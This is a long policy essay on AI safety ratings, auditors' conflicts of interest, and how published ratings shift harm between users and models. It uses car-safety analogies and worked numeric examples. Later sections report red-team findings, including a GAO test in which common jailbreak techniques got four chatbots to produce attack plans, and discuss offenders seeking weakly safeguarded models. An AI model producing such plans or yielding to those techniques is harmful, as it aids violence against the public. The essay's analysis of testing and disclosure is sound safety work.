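Many AI rules require somebody to test a system without making anything depend on the score. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with simulated attacks, but it sets no passing mark and names no rater. The act does require an outside body's certificate for some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, if the provider hasn't followed recognised standards. Providers can check their own systems for most other uses the act lists as high-risk, including software that marks pupils' work.

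California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and how much they used outside evaluators. A developer could meet the second requirement by reporting that it used none. Texas's AI law of the same year gives a company a possible defence if it discovers its own violation and has substantially followed the risk-management framework of the US standards agency, NIST. The company doesn't need a certificate to show that it followed the framework.

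Government purchasing is similar. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, but didn't require a public score. Cloud services usually also need a security authorisation called FedRAMP, which relies on an outside assessor. This comes closer to a rating-based rule, but it covers how well the service protects government data, not whether a chatbot gives bad advice to, for example, a distressed teenager.

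App stores rely mostly on what developers tell them. Apple bases an app's age rating on the developer's answers to a questionnaire. Google Play's policy on AI-generated content makes developers responsible for preventing harmful output and requires them to give users a way to report it. Neither asks for a grade from an outside safety rater.

Insurance may be where ratings matter first. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard clause to business liability policies that excludes claims involving generative AI, regardless of the model's safety rating. By contrast, a startup called AIUC combines insurance for AI agents with its own certificate, AIUC-1. The American accountants' association now pairs that certificate with SOC 2, an auditor's report on how a company protects customers' data (Desai, 2026, in *Schellman CEO*). The combined assessment includes quarterly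 technical tests of agents.

An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to set its standard honestly, unlike a rater paid only by the company it rates. But the insurer will care most about the losses it covers. If a policy covers an agent leaking a customer's records but not an AI tutor flattering a pupil into a bad decision, the certificate may do little to prevent the flattery.

Companies can also set their own rules when they buy AI. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) advises buyers to ask for current test results, independent testing where it exists, and an explanation of any change to a provider's safety commitments. Asking for this evidence seems more useful than a contract that requires the provider to have a C, since models from the same company can vary widely.

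### The auditors in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI's parent, SpaceX, signed an accord with the White House that commits them to outside assessment. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce the accord. According to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026), President Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other".

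Each company has since agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee that will review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

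A company fulfils the accord's commitment to hire an auditor by hiring one, and the published commitments don't make a model's release depend on the auditor's verdict, so the accord isn't a rating-based rule. It may still lead to one if insurers or government buyers start asking for a favourable report.

Desai criticises the accord for leaving open who counts as an independent auditor. An auditor could agree to examine only a few controls, or could have helped to design them, and customers might mistake a favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter requirements for auditors would probably bring it business. The criticism is still reasonable, because a company that picks and pays its own auditor can shop for a favourable one, as a borrower can when choosing a rating agency.

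An experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, gives the best evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied a system in which plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true level was usually higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors by lottery, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements.

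These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things together, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Pollution is also much easier to measure again than a company's safety procedures. But the design doesn't depend on the industry, and the signatories could pay into a common fund that assigned auditors to them.

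### How AI raters are funded

The Future of Life Institute, which describes itself as an independent nonprofit, is funded by donations and doesn't charge the companies it grades, so it avoids the rating agencies' conflict of interest. It has a different one because it campaigns for stricter control of AI, and it organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. A reader who opposes that campaign may suspect the grades of being too harsh. The institute's use of outside reviewers partly addresses this concern, although it chose both the reviewers and the indicators.

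Common Sense Media has closer ties to OpenAI, whose products it rates. The two partnered in 2024 to produce guidance for families, and in January 2026 they backed a joint proposal for a Californian ballot measure on children's safety. Common Sense Media has nonetheless given ChatGPT, among other chatbots, its worst rating for mental health support, which is some evidence that the partnership hasn't made its ratings more lenient.

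Gray Swan has a more direct financial interest. It sells testing to AI companies, and in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* it promises them findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card." RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure* reports that 11 recent system cards (the documents published alongside a new model) from leading AI companies name Gray Swan as a security evaluator. So some of the companies on its public tracker are also its customers, much as companies pay the agencies that rate their credit. Gray Swan's investors include the venture arms of Snowflake and Samsung.

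Gray Swan also has a reason to rate models harshly. Its *Research-First AI Security* advertises software that protects AI systems while they run, and businesses are more likely to buy protection if models look easy to attack. On 2 December 2026, the tracker added results for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". If the label means that Gray Swan hardened this version itself, the company is rating its own work against other companies' models.

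A rater can also have ties to a company it rates. Zico Kolter, Matt Fredrikson and Andy Zou started Gray Swan in 2024, according to the directory page *Gray Swan AI*, and Kolter and Fredrikson are also on the computer science faculty at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and has chaired the committee that oversees the safety of its releases. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the best score on Gray Swan's test of cheating.

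That coincidence is worth knowing about, but there are reasons not to read much into it. In Gray Swan's public contests, thousands of people attack models without knowing which company made them, and an OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Terra, was the hardest to break in the November contest. One of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks was also from OpenAI. These tests don't measure cheating, so they can't confirm Astra's score, but they make it less likely that OpenAI's models do well only because of Kolter's position.

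The tracker publishes an independence policy as part of its methodology. Anyone who wants to base a contract on Gray Swan's scores should check whether that policy covers payments from rated companies, early access to results, and decisions by staff who have ties to a provider. These rules matter more because the test items are private, so outsiders can't rerun the tests to check the scores.

Other assessors work inside the company they examine. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which study how AI models behave. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes terms on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)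 found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but thought the programme fell short of the promise.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use. A buyer would still want to see the results from both before and after the repair. The earlier result shows how well the company's own checks had worked, which is probably a better guide to its next model.

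### Small providers and the systems nobody rates

When a rule sets a cut-off, a small difference in score can decide whether a model is allowed. On Gray Swan's test of safeguards against chemical misuse, the chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If a rule admitted only models below 5%, Google would gain a great deal from a reduction of less than one percentage point and nothing from any further improvement, much like the refrigerator makers who stopped at the Energy Star line. For a tutoring app, the difference between 4.9% and 5.7% on this test would hardly matter.

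A certificate also costs a small provider more per customer. Suppose an annual assessment costs $100,000. A provider serving 5,000 schools can recover that by charging each one $20, while a provider serving 50 schools would need $2,000 from each. The small provider might leave the market even if its model was safer. Desai warns that smaller firms could find assurance too expensive, and suggests matching the requirements to the risk.

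This is less of a problem when the rater pays for the test, as Gray Swan and the Future of Life Institute do for their public ratings. But raters have limited time and tend to start with well-known companies. The institute's AI Safety Index covers nine companies. If a rule required a C from the index, a small provider that the institute had never graded would fail to meet the requirement, even though no one had examined its model.

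Deployers that use an excluded model can switch to an approved one, which may cost more. They can keep the old model and sell to customers whom the rule doesn't cover, just as downgraded bonds end up with investors who face no such limits. Or they can download an open-weight model and run it themselves, in which case a customer may not be able to tell which model it is.

Some buyers won't be able to afford an approved product. In a hypothetical district, 200 schools use an AI tutor that gives each school six harmful answers a term, or 1,200 in total. A new rule then requires a certified model, and 170 schools buy a tutor that gives each school two. The other 30 can't afford it, so their pupils use a free, unrated chatbot that gives each school 20. The district's total falls to 940, but the number in those 30 schools rises from 180 to 600.

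The rule reduces the district's total to 940 harmful answers. But the thirty schools that could least afford the certified tutor now get more than three times as many harmful answers as before. If the free chatbot gave each of those schools more than about 29 harmful answers, the rule would increase the district's total. The district wouldn't see the harm at these schools if its records covered only the tutors it had approved.

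## Where the risk ends up

A rating could affect a whole market the way the certification rule affected the hypothetical district, lowering total harm but leaving people who can't afford the safer product worse off. It could also raise total harm. To find out which happens, a researcher would need to know how many people of each type use each model, how they use it, and how often it causes harm.

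### Adding up the harm

Call the number of users n, their exposure m and the model's harm rate r. Exposure is how much risky use someone makes of a model, compared with an average user, whose exposure is 1. A pupil who asks an AI tutor only about fractions has a low exposure, and one who also asks it about self-harm has a high one. The harm rate is the number of harms a month per user with average exposure. Then

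total harm = sum of n × m × r

where the sum covers every type of user, g, and every model, j. When a rating comes out and people or suppliers respond, the change in the total has two parts:

sorting = sum of (n after − n before) × m × r before

product change = sum of n after × m × (r after − r before)

The sorting part uses the old harm rates, and the product-change part uses the new numbers of users.

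In an invented example, models A and B have 500,000 users each. A causes 1 harm a month per 10,000 users and B causes 5, for a total of 300 a month. Of B's users, 200,000 are careful and have an exposure of 0.5, while the other 300,000 have an exposure of 4/3. All the careful users then move to A because of a rating.

| Situation | Harms on A | Harms on B | Total | B's harms per 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
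| Before the rating | 50 | 250 | 300 | 5 |
| Careful users have moved to A | 60 | 200 | 260 | 6.7 |
| B's provider then weakens its safeguards | 60 | 280 | 340 | 9.3 |
| Instead, A's price rises and 100,000 of its users move to B | 50 | 250 | 300 | 6.3 |

The careful users suffered 50 harms a month on B and suffer 10 on A, so their switch prevents 40 harms a month. B's harm rate per remaining user rises by a third, as it did for the schools that stayed on model B, even though the model hasn't changed.

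In the third row, B's provider lets the model's harm rate rise from 5 to 7 per 10,000. This adds 80 harms, and the total is higher than before the rating. The break-even rate is 6, so a 20% increase in the harm rate cancels the benefit of 40% of B's users leaving, because those who stayed account for four-fifths of the exposure.

B's provider might weaken its safeguards if the customers who valued them have left and the rest mostly notice the cost or the refusals. It could equally strengthen them to win customers back, or because its engineers dislike a bad score, which seems to be why Pennsylvania's surgeons improved. If the provider cut B's rate to 4, the total would fall to 220. No measurement from an AI market shows which response is more common.

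The split between sorting and product change depends partly on the order of the calculation. If the change in B's model is counted first, it adds 100 harms, and the careful users' move then removes 60. The total is 340 in either order, but the move removes more harms when the model those users leave is worse.

The effect also depends heavily on which users switch. Every 10,000 careful users who switch prevent 2 harms a month, while the same number of other users would prevent 5.3. A provider can sometimes move the riskier use itself. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company sends sensitive conversations from its other models to safer ones, so the riskiest use changes models without the user having to read a rating.

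The last row of the table shows what could happen if A's provider raises its price after the careful users arrive. If 100,000 of A's original users, with average exposure, switch to B, they add 40 harms and bring the total back to 300. A's market share has risen from 50% to 60%, but users are no safer on average. The careful users face less risk, while those who left over the price face more. If those who left had an exposure of 4/3, only 75,000 of them would need to switch to add the same 40 harms.

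Switching to a model that really is safer can't by itself raise total risk, provided that people use the new model as they used the old one. In this example, total risk rises only when B gets worse. The rise in A's price cancels the gain from switching by pushing other people towards B. A rater who saw only that A was gaining customers would miss both effects.

### Poorer drivers and older cars

The careful users in the example moved first, and there is some evidence that careful car buyers do the same. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, found that safety-conscious drivers in Washington State were more likely than others to get cars with airbags and antilock brakes when both were still optional.

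The vehicles people drive also differ with income. Metzger and colleagues (2020), in *Vehicle safety characteristics in vulnerable driver populations*, estimated what people in New Jersey drove between 2010 and 2017. They took crashes between vehicles in which only one driver was at fault and treated the other drivers as a fair sample of the traffic, because studying everyone who crashed would have given too much weight to bad drivers. Their data cover 983,372 drivers.

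Drivers under 21 in the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods had cars with a median age of 11 years, compared with 6 years in the richest fifth. Young drivers from rich neighbourhoods were 53% more likely than those from poor ones to have side airbags, and drivers over 65 from rich neighbourhoods were 35% more likely, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Study finds younger and older drivers more likely drive older less safe*. Young drivers crash more than any other age group, and the oldest drivers are the most likely to die in a crash. In the formula's terms, some people with the highest exposure also have the products with the highest harm rates.

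Ratings didn't necessarily cause this gap. New safety features arrive first in new cars, which most poorer people can't afford, and the study didn't test what would have happened without crash ratings. The study does show that decades of published ratings have not closed the gap. Metzger points out that some cars with the main safety features cost less than $7,000, so price may not be the whole explanation, and better information about used cars might help some poorer drivers.

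An AI market doesn't have to produce the same pattern. Each safer car needs its own steel and airbags, which add to its cost, but an AI provider can give free users the same safeguards as subscribers at little extra cost. Richer and poorer Americans do tend to use different assistants, but probably not because of safety.

### Cars sold in South Africa

Suppliers can also sell different levels of safety in different countries. Global NCAP, a British charity, works with the Automobile Association of South Africa to buy basic car models there anonymously and crash-test them. South African law doesn't require such tests. The table gives ratings for six cars, out of five stars.

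| Car as sold in South Africa | Stars for protecting adults | Side airbags for the head as standard |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Grand i10 | 0 | no |
| Toyota Starlet with two airbags | 0 | no |
| Kia Sonet | 1 | no |
| Haval Jolion | 2 | no |
| Toyota Corolla Cross | 2 | no |
| Toyota Starlet with six airbags | 4 | yes |

Global NCAP's *No excuse for lack of side head protection* criticises Toyota for fitting better protection as standard in other parts of the world than in the Corolla Cross it builds in South Africa for South Africans. The Hyundai Grand i10 also lacked electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep control of the car on bends and slippery roads. Global NCAP's *Hyundai falls short with zero star result in Africa* calls this a "double standard" for poorer countries. Global NCAP is a charity that campaigns for safer cars, so its language is strong, but the missing equipment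 isn't in dispute.

Global NCAP's zero-star rating of the Toyota Starlet can't have caused Toyota to introduce the six-airbag version. Global NCAP published the zero-star result in May 2026 and a four-star one in September. Toyota had started selling the six-airbag version in South Africa in September 2025, eight months before the zero-star result, according to the Automobile Association of South Africa's *Starless Toyota Starlet receives zero stars in SaferCarsForAfrica test*. Twelve years of the charity's earlier tests may have put pressure on Toyota, but so may Toyota's competitors.

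The new version earned four stars, but Global NCAP's *Toyota Starlet* reports that the bodyshell was still unstable in the frontal test and that child protection stayed at three stars. Toyota had declined to volunteer the new version, so the charity paid for the test.

More than 20,000 South Africans had already bought the two-airbag Starlet, and the new version doesn't make their cars safer. The Automobile Association suspects that many of them don't know about the upgrade. It also warns that rental companies and employers have two-airbag Starlets in their fleets. It advises anyone given a Starlet to look for airbag markings on the roof lining and door pillar, and to ask for a different car if the markings are missing.

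A company that runs its own AI model can improve it for every user overnight, whereas Toyota can't add four airbags to an older Starlet by software update. But people who have downloaded an open-weight model, like owners of the older Starlet, keep the old version until they choose to replace it.

A Corolla Cross sold with side head protection in one country and without it in another needs two ratings. Similarly, if an AI provider offered weaker safeguards on its free plan, or in languages it had tested less, a single score for the model would mislead people using the worse version.

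### Riskier use of safer products

A safer product may change how people behave. A driver with airbags might go faster, and a teacher who trusts a highly rated tutor might stop reading what it tells pupils. The harm rate falls but exposure rises, which adds a third part to the change in total harm:

riskier use = sum of n after × (m after − m before) × r after

A feature that cuts the harm rate by 20% loses all its benefit if exposure rises by 25%. The careful users who moved from B to A would need to take five times as many risks as before to lose the benefit of switching. Riskier use is therefore much more likely to cancel a small improvement than a large one.

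Economists have argued since 1975 about whether people respond to safety measures by taking more risks. That year, Sam Peltzman concluded that drivers had offset the benefits of the 1960s car safety rules by driving more dangerously. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also found some offsetting but estimated that the protection from the safety devices far outweighed it. The evidence is still disputed. Winston and colleagues wrote in 2006 that most tests had found offsetting behaviour, while *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper about HIV prevention drugs, states that later research proved Peltzman's results wrong.

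Winston and colleagues followed 1,307 drivers, of whom 271 switched to a car with airbags between 1992 and 1996 and 270 to one with antilock brakes. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. The researchers concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The study did not measure how fast anyone drove, and it included only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. Engineers had expected airbags to prevent about 20% of injuries, and at most a third of the cars had them, so the expected benefit in this sample was roughly one fewer such accident, which no statistical method could have detected reliably. The result for antilock brakes is more informative, because the brakes should prevent collisions and the sample had more than 600 collisions. But that result may only reflect some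 drivers using the brakes wrongly.

Two of the same economists have since got a different answer from a much larger dataset. *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) used records of every vehicle registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018 to study driver-assistance systems, such as automatic braking and blind-spot warnings. It compared versions of the same vehicle model that got the system in different years. The systems cut a driver's risk of an accident by 11% to 14%, and the risk of a fatal single-vehicle accident by about a third.

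These figures already include any change in how people drove, so riskier driving can't have cancelled the benefit. People with the systems also didn't drive noticeably more miles. Unlike in the 2006 study, there was little sign that safer drivers were more likely to choose the better-equipped cars. Buyers of the newly equipped versions were slightly more likely to be educated and married, but were similar to other buyers in age and income.

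The difference between the studies may come from the technology as well as the data. An airbag makes a crash less painful, so a driver has less reason to avoid one. An automatic brake prevents the crash, and its warnings may make people drive more carefully.

Motor racing shows that both effects can occur together. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* cites a study of NASCAR, the American stock-car series. Compulsory head and neck restraints almost ended serious injuries to drivers, but accidents per race increased. Racing drivers get paid for taking risks, so ordinary drivers would probably react less.

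People may also respond to how safe everyone else has become. In *COVID-19 vaccination, risk-compensatory behaviours, and contacts in the UK*, people's own vaccination had no overall relation to how much they went out and met others, but they did both more as vaccination in the wider population rose. If AI users behaved similarly, a general belief that AI had become safe could make them careless even with a low-rated model.

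There is little direct evidence on AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) repeats the claim that safety features can lead to riskier behaviour, but takes it from writing about seat belts. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) is closer to direct evidence: some participants who trusted chatbots highly accepted answers without checking them, even with fact-checking tools available, and others asked the same chatbot to check its own answer. Participants also agreed more often with a chatbot with a warm manner, specifically when it was wrong. This suggests that a good safety rating could reduce checking if it made people trust a chatbot more.

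A rating may not have that effect, though. In an experiment by Erlei, Cau and colleagues, participants who saw accuracy scores chose better AI systems but did not hand over more decisions. Tausch and colleagues found no measurable increase in trust when an investment adviser was certified, and they mention a theory that labels raise trust only up to a "tipping point". If that theory is right, people who already trust a chatbot would not become more careless on seeing a good grade. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) argues that everyday users may check answers out of habit, whatever their level of trust, because looking something up is quick. Its review found no direct test of whether trust reduces checking in everyday chatbot use.

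Deployers could affect where the risk ends up more than users do. A school that buys an AI tutor with a top safety rating might let younger pupils use it, or leave pupils alone with it for longer. Exposure would then rise even if no pupil behaved differently. Some of that extra use could be worthwhile, but the added exposure is a loss for anyone who bears the risk without getting the benefit.

### Harm to people who use neither model

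So far the formula counts only harm to users. Suppose B's users also cause 100 harms a month to other people, through scams or faked images, and the 300,000 who stayed on B cause all of them. The careful users' move doesn't reduce those 100 harms, so the total falls from 400 to 360, a drop of 10% instead of 13%.

Such harm may be a large part of the total. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) examined 499 publicly reported incidents involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video. Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system. Malicious use was the most common cause. It was a factor in 198 incidents, many of which involved faked pictures or voices of real people. Harm to users came more often from technical faults such as invented facts.

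An earlier analysis of 639 incidents, covering all kinds of AI, found that the vast majority harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which is plausible because earlier systems couldn't fake a colleague's voice. But incident databases rely on what journalists and others report, and a faked video of a politician is more newsworthy than a user's slowly growing dependence on a chatbot. Users' share of the harm is therefore probably larger than their share of the 499 incidents.

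Users have little reason to choose a model that protects strangers, and some people want weak safeguards so that they can harm others. Suppliers may also overlook harms to strangers. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares AI incidents with the risks that companies described in their filings to the American securities regulator, where they must disclose risks that could matter financially to investors.

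The researchers could check company filings from before and after 1,901 incidents. In half of those incidents, the company never mentioned the type of risk involved. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk in 67% of cases in which a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but in 2% of cases involving damage to things like the news media or democratic processes. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about the first kind of harm but not the second.

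The undisclosed share depends somewhat on how finely the risks are divided. It falls from 50% with 24 types of risk to 42% with seven broad types, and it is still 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts as disclosure. Silence in a filing doesn't prove that a company ignored the risk. But a rater who relied on these filings would learn much more about the dangers to the company than about those to outsiders.

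Car ratings have the same gap. The stars for adult protection cover only people inside the car, so the Starlet's extra airbags don't protect the people it hits. South Africa has more than 12,000 road deaths a year, and about 42% of the dead are pedestrians, according to Global NCAP's *Two to Four Stars for Renault Kiger*. The airbags could even endanger pedestrians if they led drivers to take more risks. *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited* (1993) notes that some studies had found more accidents among pedestrians and motorcyclists when cars became safer for their occupants.

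Some AI safeguards protect both the user and other people, as automatic braking can protect both the driver and a pedestrian. But an AI tutor that responds well to a distressed pupil mainly protects that pupil, while a model that refuses to make a sexual image of a classmate protects someone who may never have used it. If an overall safety score combines the two, a school can't tell which kind of protection it is buying.

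### What nobody has measured for AI

Nobody appears to have filled in this formula with data from a real AI market. The number of users, n, is the easiest part to estimate, but even that data is incomplete. Surveys measure how many people use ChatGPT or Claude, but not how many of each one's users are careful or careless, or how many people use a model inside another company's product.

Data on users' exposure are incomplete and come mostly from the providers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a belief that others were persecuting them. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The risk was higher in conversations about relationships and health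 than in technical ones, which supports treating some users as more exposed than others.

These are rates of potential harm, because the researchers mostly couldn't see what people did afterwards. They also cover a single provider, so they can't show whether riskier users gather on lower-rated models. In separate data, users approved more of conversations with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm than of other conversations, so user satisfaction would be a poor substitute for measuring harm.

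OpenAI has published similar estimates for ChatGPT, along with the effect of a 2025 update to its default model. In the table, a bad answer is one that didn't fully meet the company's standard. The test column compares the shares of bad answers before and after the update, using conversations that OpenAI chose for their difficulty.

| Type of conversation | Users showing signs of it in a week | Fall in bad answers on hard tests | Estimated fall in real use |
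|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 89% (from 73% to 8%) | 65% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 0.15% | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | about 80% |

Of the more than 800 million weekly users at about that time, 0.15% is roughly 1.2 million people. The update is a good example of product change because it reached them without their having to switch. But the tests overstated the improvement for two of the three types. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary traffic.

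The real-use figures are also only relative. A 65% drop could mean that bad answers went from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the first drop would prevent ten times as many. Without the starting rate, nobody outside the company can work out r for ChatGPT or compare it with another provider's model. Many people who get a bad answer will also come to no harm.

Incident counts don't reliably show where the risk ends up, even when corrected for the number of users. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that reports could also rise because journalists have become more interested. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 incidents involving children and AI but didn't record which company provided or deployed the system, so its data can't show whether highly rated providers have fewer incidents. It also warns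 that slow harms, such as growing dependence, rarely produce an event that anyone reports.

Self-driving cars are the exception. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions, and the state also has records of the miles the cars drive. Abraham and colleagues could therefore calculate collisions per mile instead of estimating them from news stories.

For chatbots, the nearest equivalent would be compulsory reports of serious harm and counts of each provider's conversations by topic and age group. Researchers would also need to follow a sample of users as they moved between models after a new rating came out. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether harm fell on a low-rated model because its provider had improved it or because the people most at risk had moved somewhere nobody was counting harm.

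## People who seek out models with weak safeguards

Some people would move to a low-rated model on purpose. Someone who wants help with a scam or an attack can use the same safety table that a school uses to find a safe model, and pick one with a low rating. In the harm formula, such a person has very high exposure and looks for the highest harm rate.

Suppose 1,000 scammers each ask an AI model for help once a month. Half use model A, which refuses 95% of these requests, and half use model B, which refuses 40%. A rater then publishes both refusal rates, and 400 of the scammers using A switch to B.

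| Situation | Scams A helps with | Scams B helps with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rating | 25 | 300 | 325 |
| 400 scammers have moved to B | 5 | 540 | 545 |
| B's provider then raises its refusal rate to 90% | 5 | 90 | 95 |

Publishing the table raises the total by two-thirds if B's provider does nothing. If the provider raises B's refusal rate to about 64%, the total returns to 325, and a higher rate would bring it below that. The last row is optimistic, because some scammers would look for a third model. Whether raters should name weak models therefore depends on how many offenders would have found those models anyway and on whether the providers respond.

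### What a table is worth to an offender

Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, discuss AI-generated child sexual abuse material in *Position*, a paper presented at a machine learning conference in July. They argue that transparency about safeguards helps people acting in good faith find well-protected models, but also helps offenders find vulnerable ones. They give no data on how many offenders read such disclosures, so the argument is plausible but unproven. They still favour disclosure, and want lawmakers to make developers say whether they filtered abuse material out of their training data.

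Companies currently disclose too little to help offenders or parents much in choosing a model. Kale and colleagues checked the public documents for 14 widely used image and video generators. Nine had a model card or similar document, and only two, both versions of OpenAI's Sora, reported any evaluation aimed at child sexual abuse material. They warn that missing documentation doesn't mean missing safeguards. An offender who chose a model because it lacked this documentation might run into a strict filter, and a careful parent might avoid the same model needlessly.

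Raters would also struggle to publish a direct score for this harm. Generating such material is illegal in the United States even for a safety test, so developers either test stand-in concepts or don't test at all. Kale and colleagues want a legal way for vetted institutions to run secure evaluations. Those institutions could report a weakness to the developer without making it public.

For other harms, the value of a table to an offender depends on how rare weak models are. If K of N models are weak, someone who tries them in random order needs on average

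(N + 1) / (K + 1)

attempts to reach a weak one. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten leading chatbots with questions from supposed would-be attackers and published the results by name. According to the security association ASIS, eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. With eight weak chatbots out of ten, an offender needs about 1.2 attempts to reach one, so a published table saves almost nothing. If only one of the ten were weak, the offender would need 5.5 attempts, and a table would save 4.5 of them. Naming weak models becomes riskier as the rest of the market improves.

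Those extra attempts are also risky for the offender, because a provider may suspend the account or call the police. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). An offender who goes straight to a model with weak safeguards avoids the companies most likely to notice.

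Not all offenders look for weak safeguards, however. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) mentions that users in Yemen tried and failed to build missiles with help from Anthropic's model. Anthropic has the best company grade in the AI Safety Index, so these users evidently weren't seeking a poorly rated company. One case can't show how common this is, but people with harmful aims may often use whichever chatbot they already know. If so, strong safeguards on the most popular models would stop many of them, whatever raters publish.

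### Four named chatbots and four letters

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, recently chose to publish test results without saying which product each came from. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names the four chatbots it tested in spring 2026: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. In under 12 hours, each one produced a viable plan for either a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. All four had safeguards that responded, for instance by refusing requests or suspending accounts, but the investigators got past them with common techniques.

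The report labels the four platforms A to D. GAO assigned the letters at random, so they don't help a reader identify the platforms. GAO's summary gives no reason for this, but ABC News reports that the agency redacted specific results and model information to prevent misuse of its work.

Careful users lost very little when GAO withheld the chatbots' names. GAO tested each chatbot once and used only two chatbots per scenario, so the results couldn't have supported a ranking. They show that none of the four was immune, which readers can learn without knowing which letter stands for which chatbot. But a would-be attacker could have used the names to find out which chatbot had produced which kind of plan. GAO's decision looks right for this test, though it would be harder to defend for one that ran hundreds of trials on each model and found large differences.

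The anonymity made it harder to hold any one company to account. GAO shared its findings with the companies on request, but *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it couldn't verify them. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. All four companies said they had improved their safeguards since the tests, but the public can't check whether the company with the worst result improved the most.

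Anonymous results can still put pressure on a whole industry. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January and has promised that one of the first hearings will be on AI risks. A resulting law could make every provider improve, even if no customers switch. Until then, the bad publicity affects providers with weak safeguards and their more careful rivals equally.

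Bot Mutiny notes that GAO did not consider the information in the plans new. The chatbots had put it together in hours instead of weeks or months. People who want to publish names make a similar argument about ratings. They say a determined offender could find a weak model anyway, and a table only shortens the search.

### Evidence from software flaws

Some evidence supports that view. Kale and colleagues report that hosting sites, app stores and search engines already make harmful models easy to find, and that offenders work together to get around safeguards. But this doesn't show how much difference a shorter search makes. The best measurements come from computer security, where researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish software flaws.

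Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched records from 11 million computers for attacks that used a flaw before anyone had published it. They found 18 such flaws, which attackers had used for an average of 312 days before publication. After publication, the number of attacks using them rose between twofold and 100,000-fold. Skilled attackers already knew about these flaws, but publishing them seems to have helped many others. The study included only flaws that somebody was already exploiting, so it can't show how many secret flaws went unused.

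Publication also made suppliers fix flaws sooner. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that disclosing a flaw made the software's maker almost two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. This is the strongest evidence that secrecy protects weak suppliers, because the same companies were slower to repair flaws their customers didn't know about.

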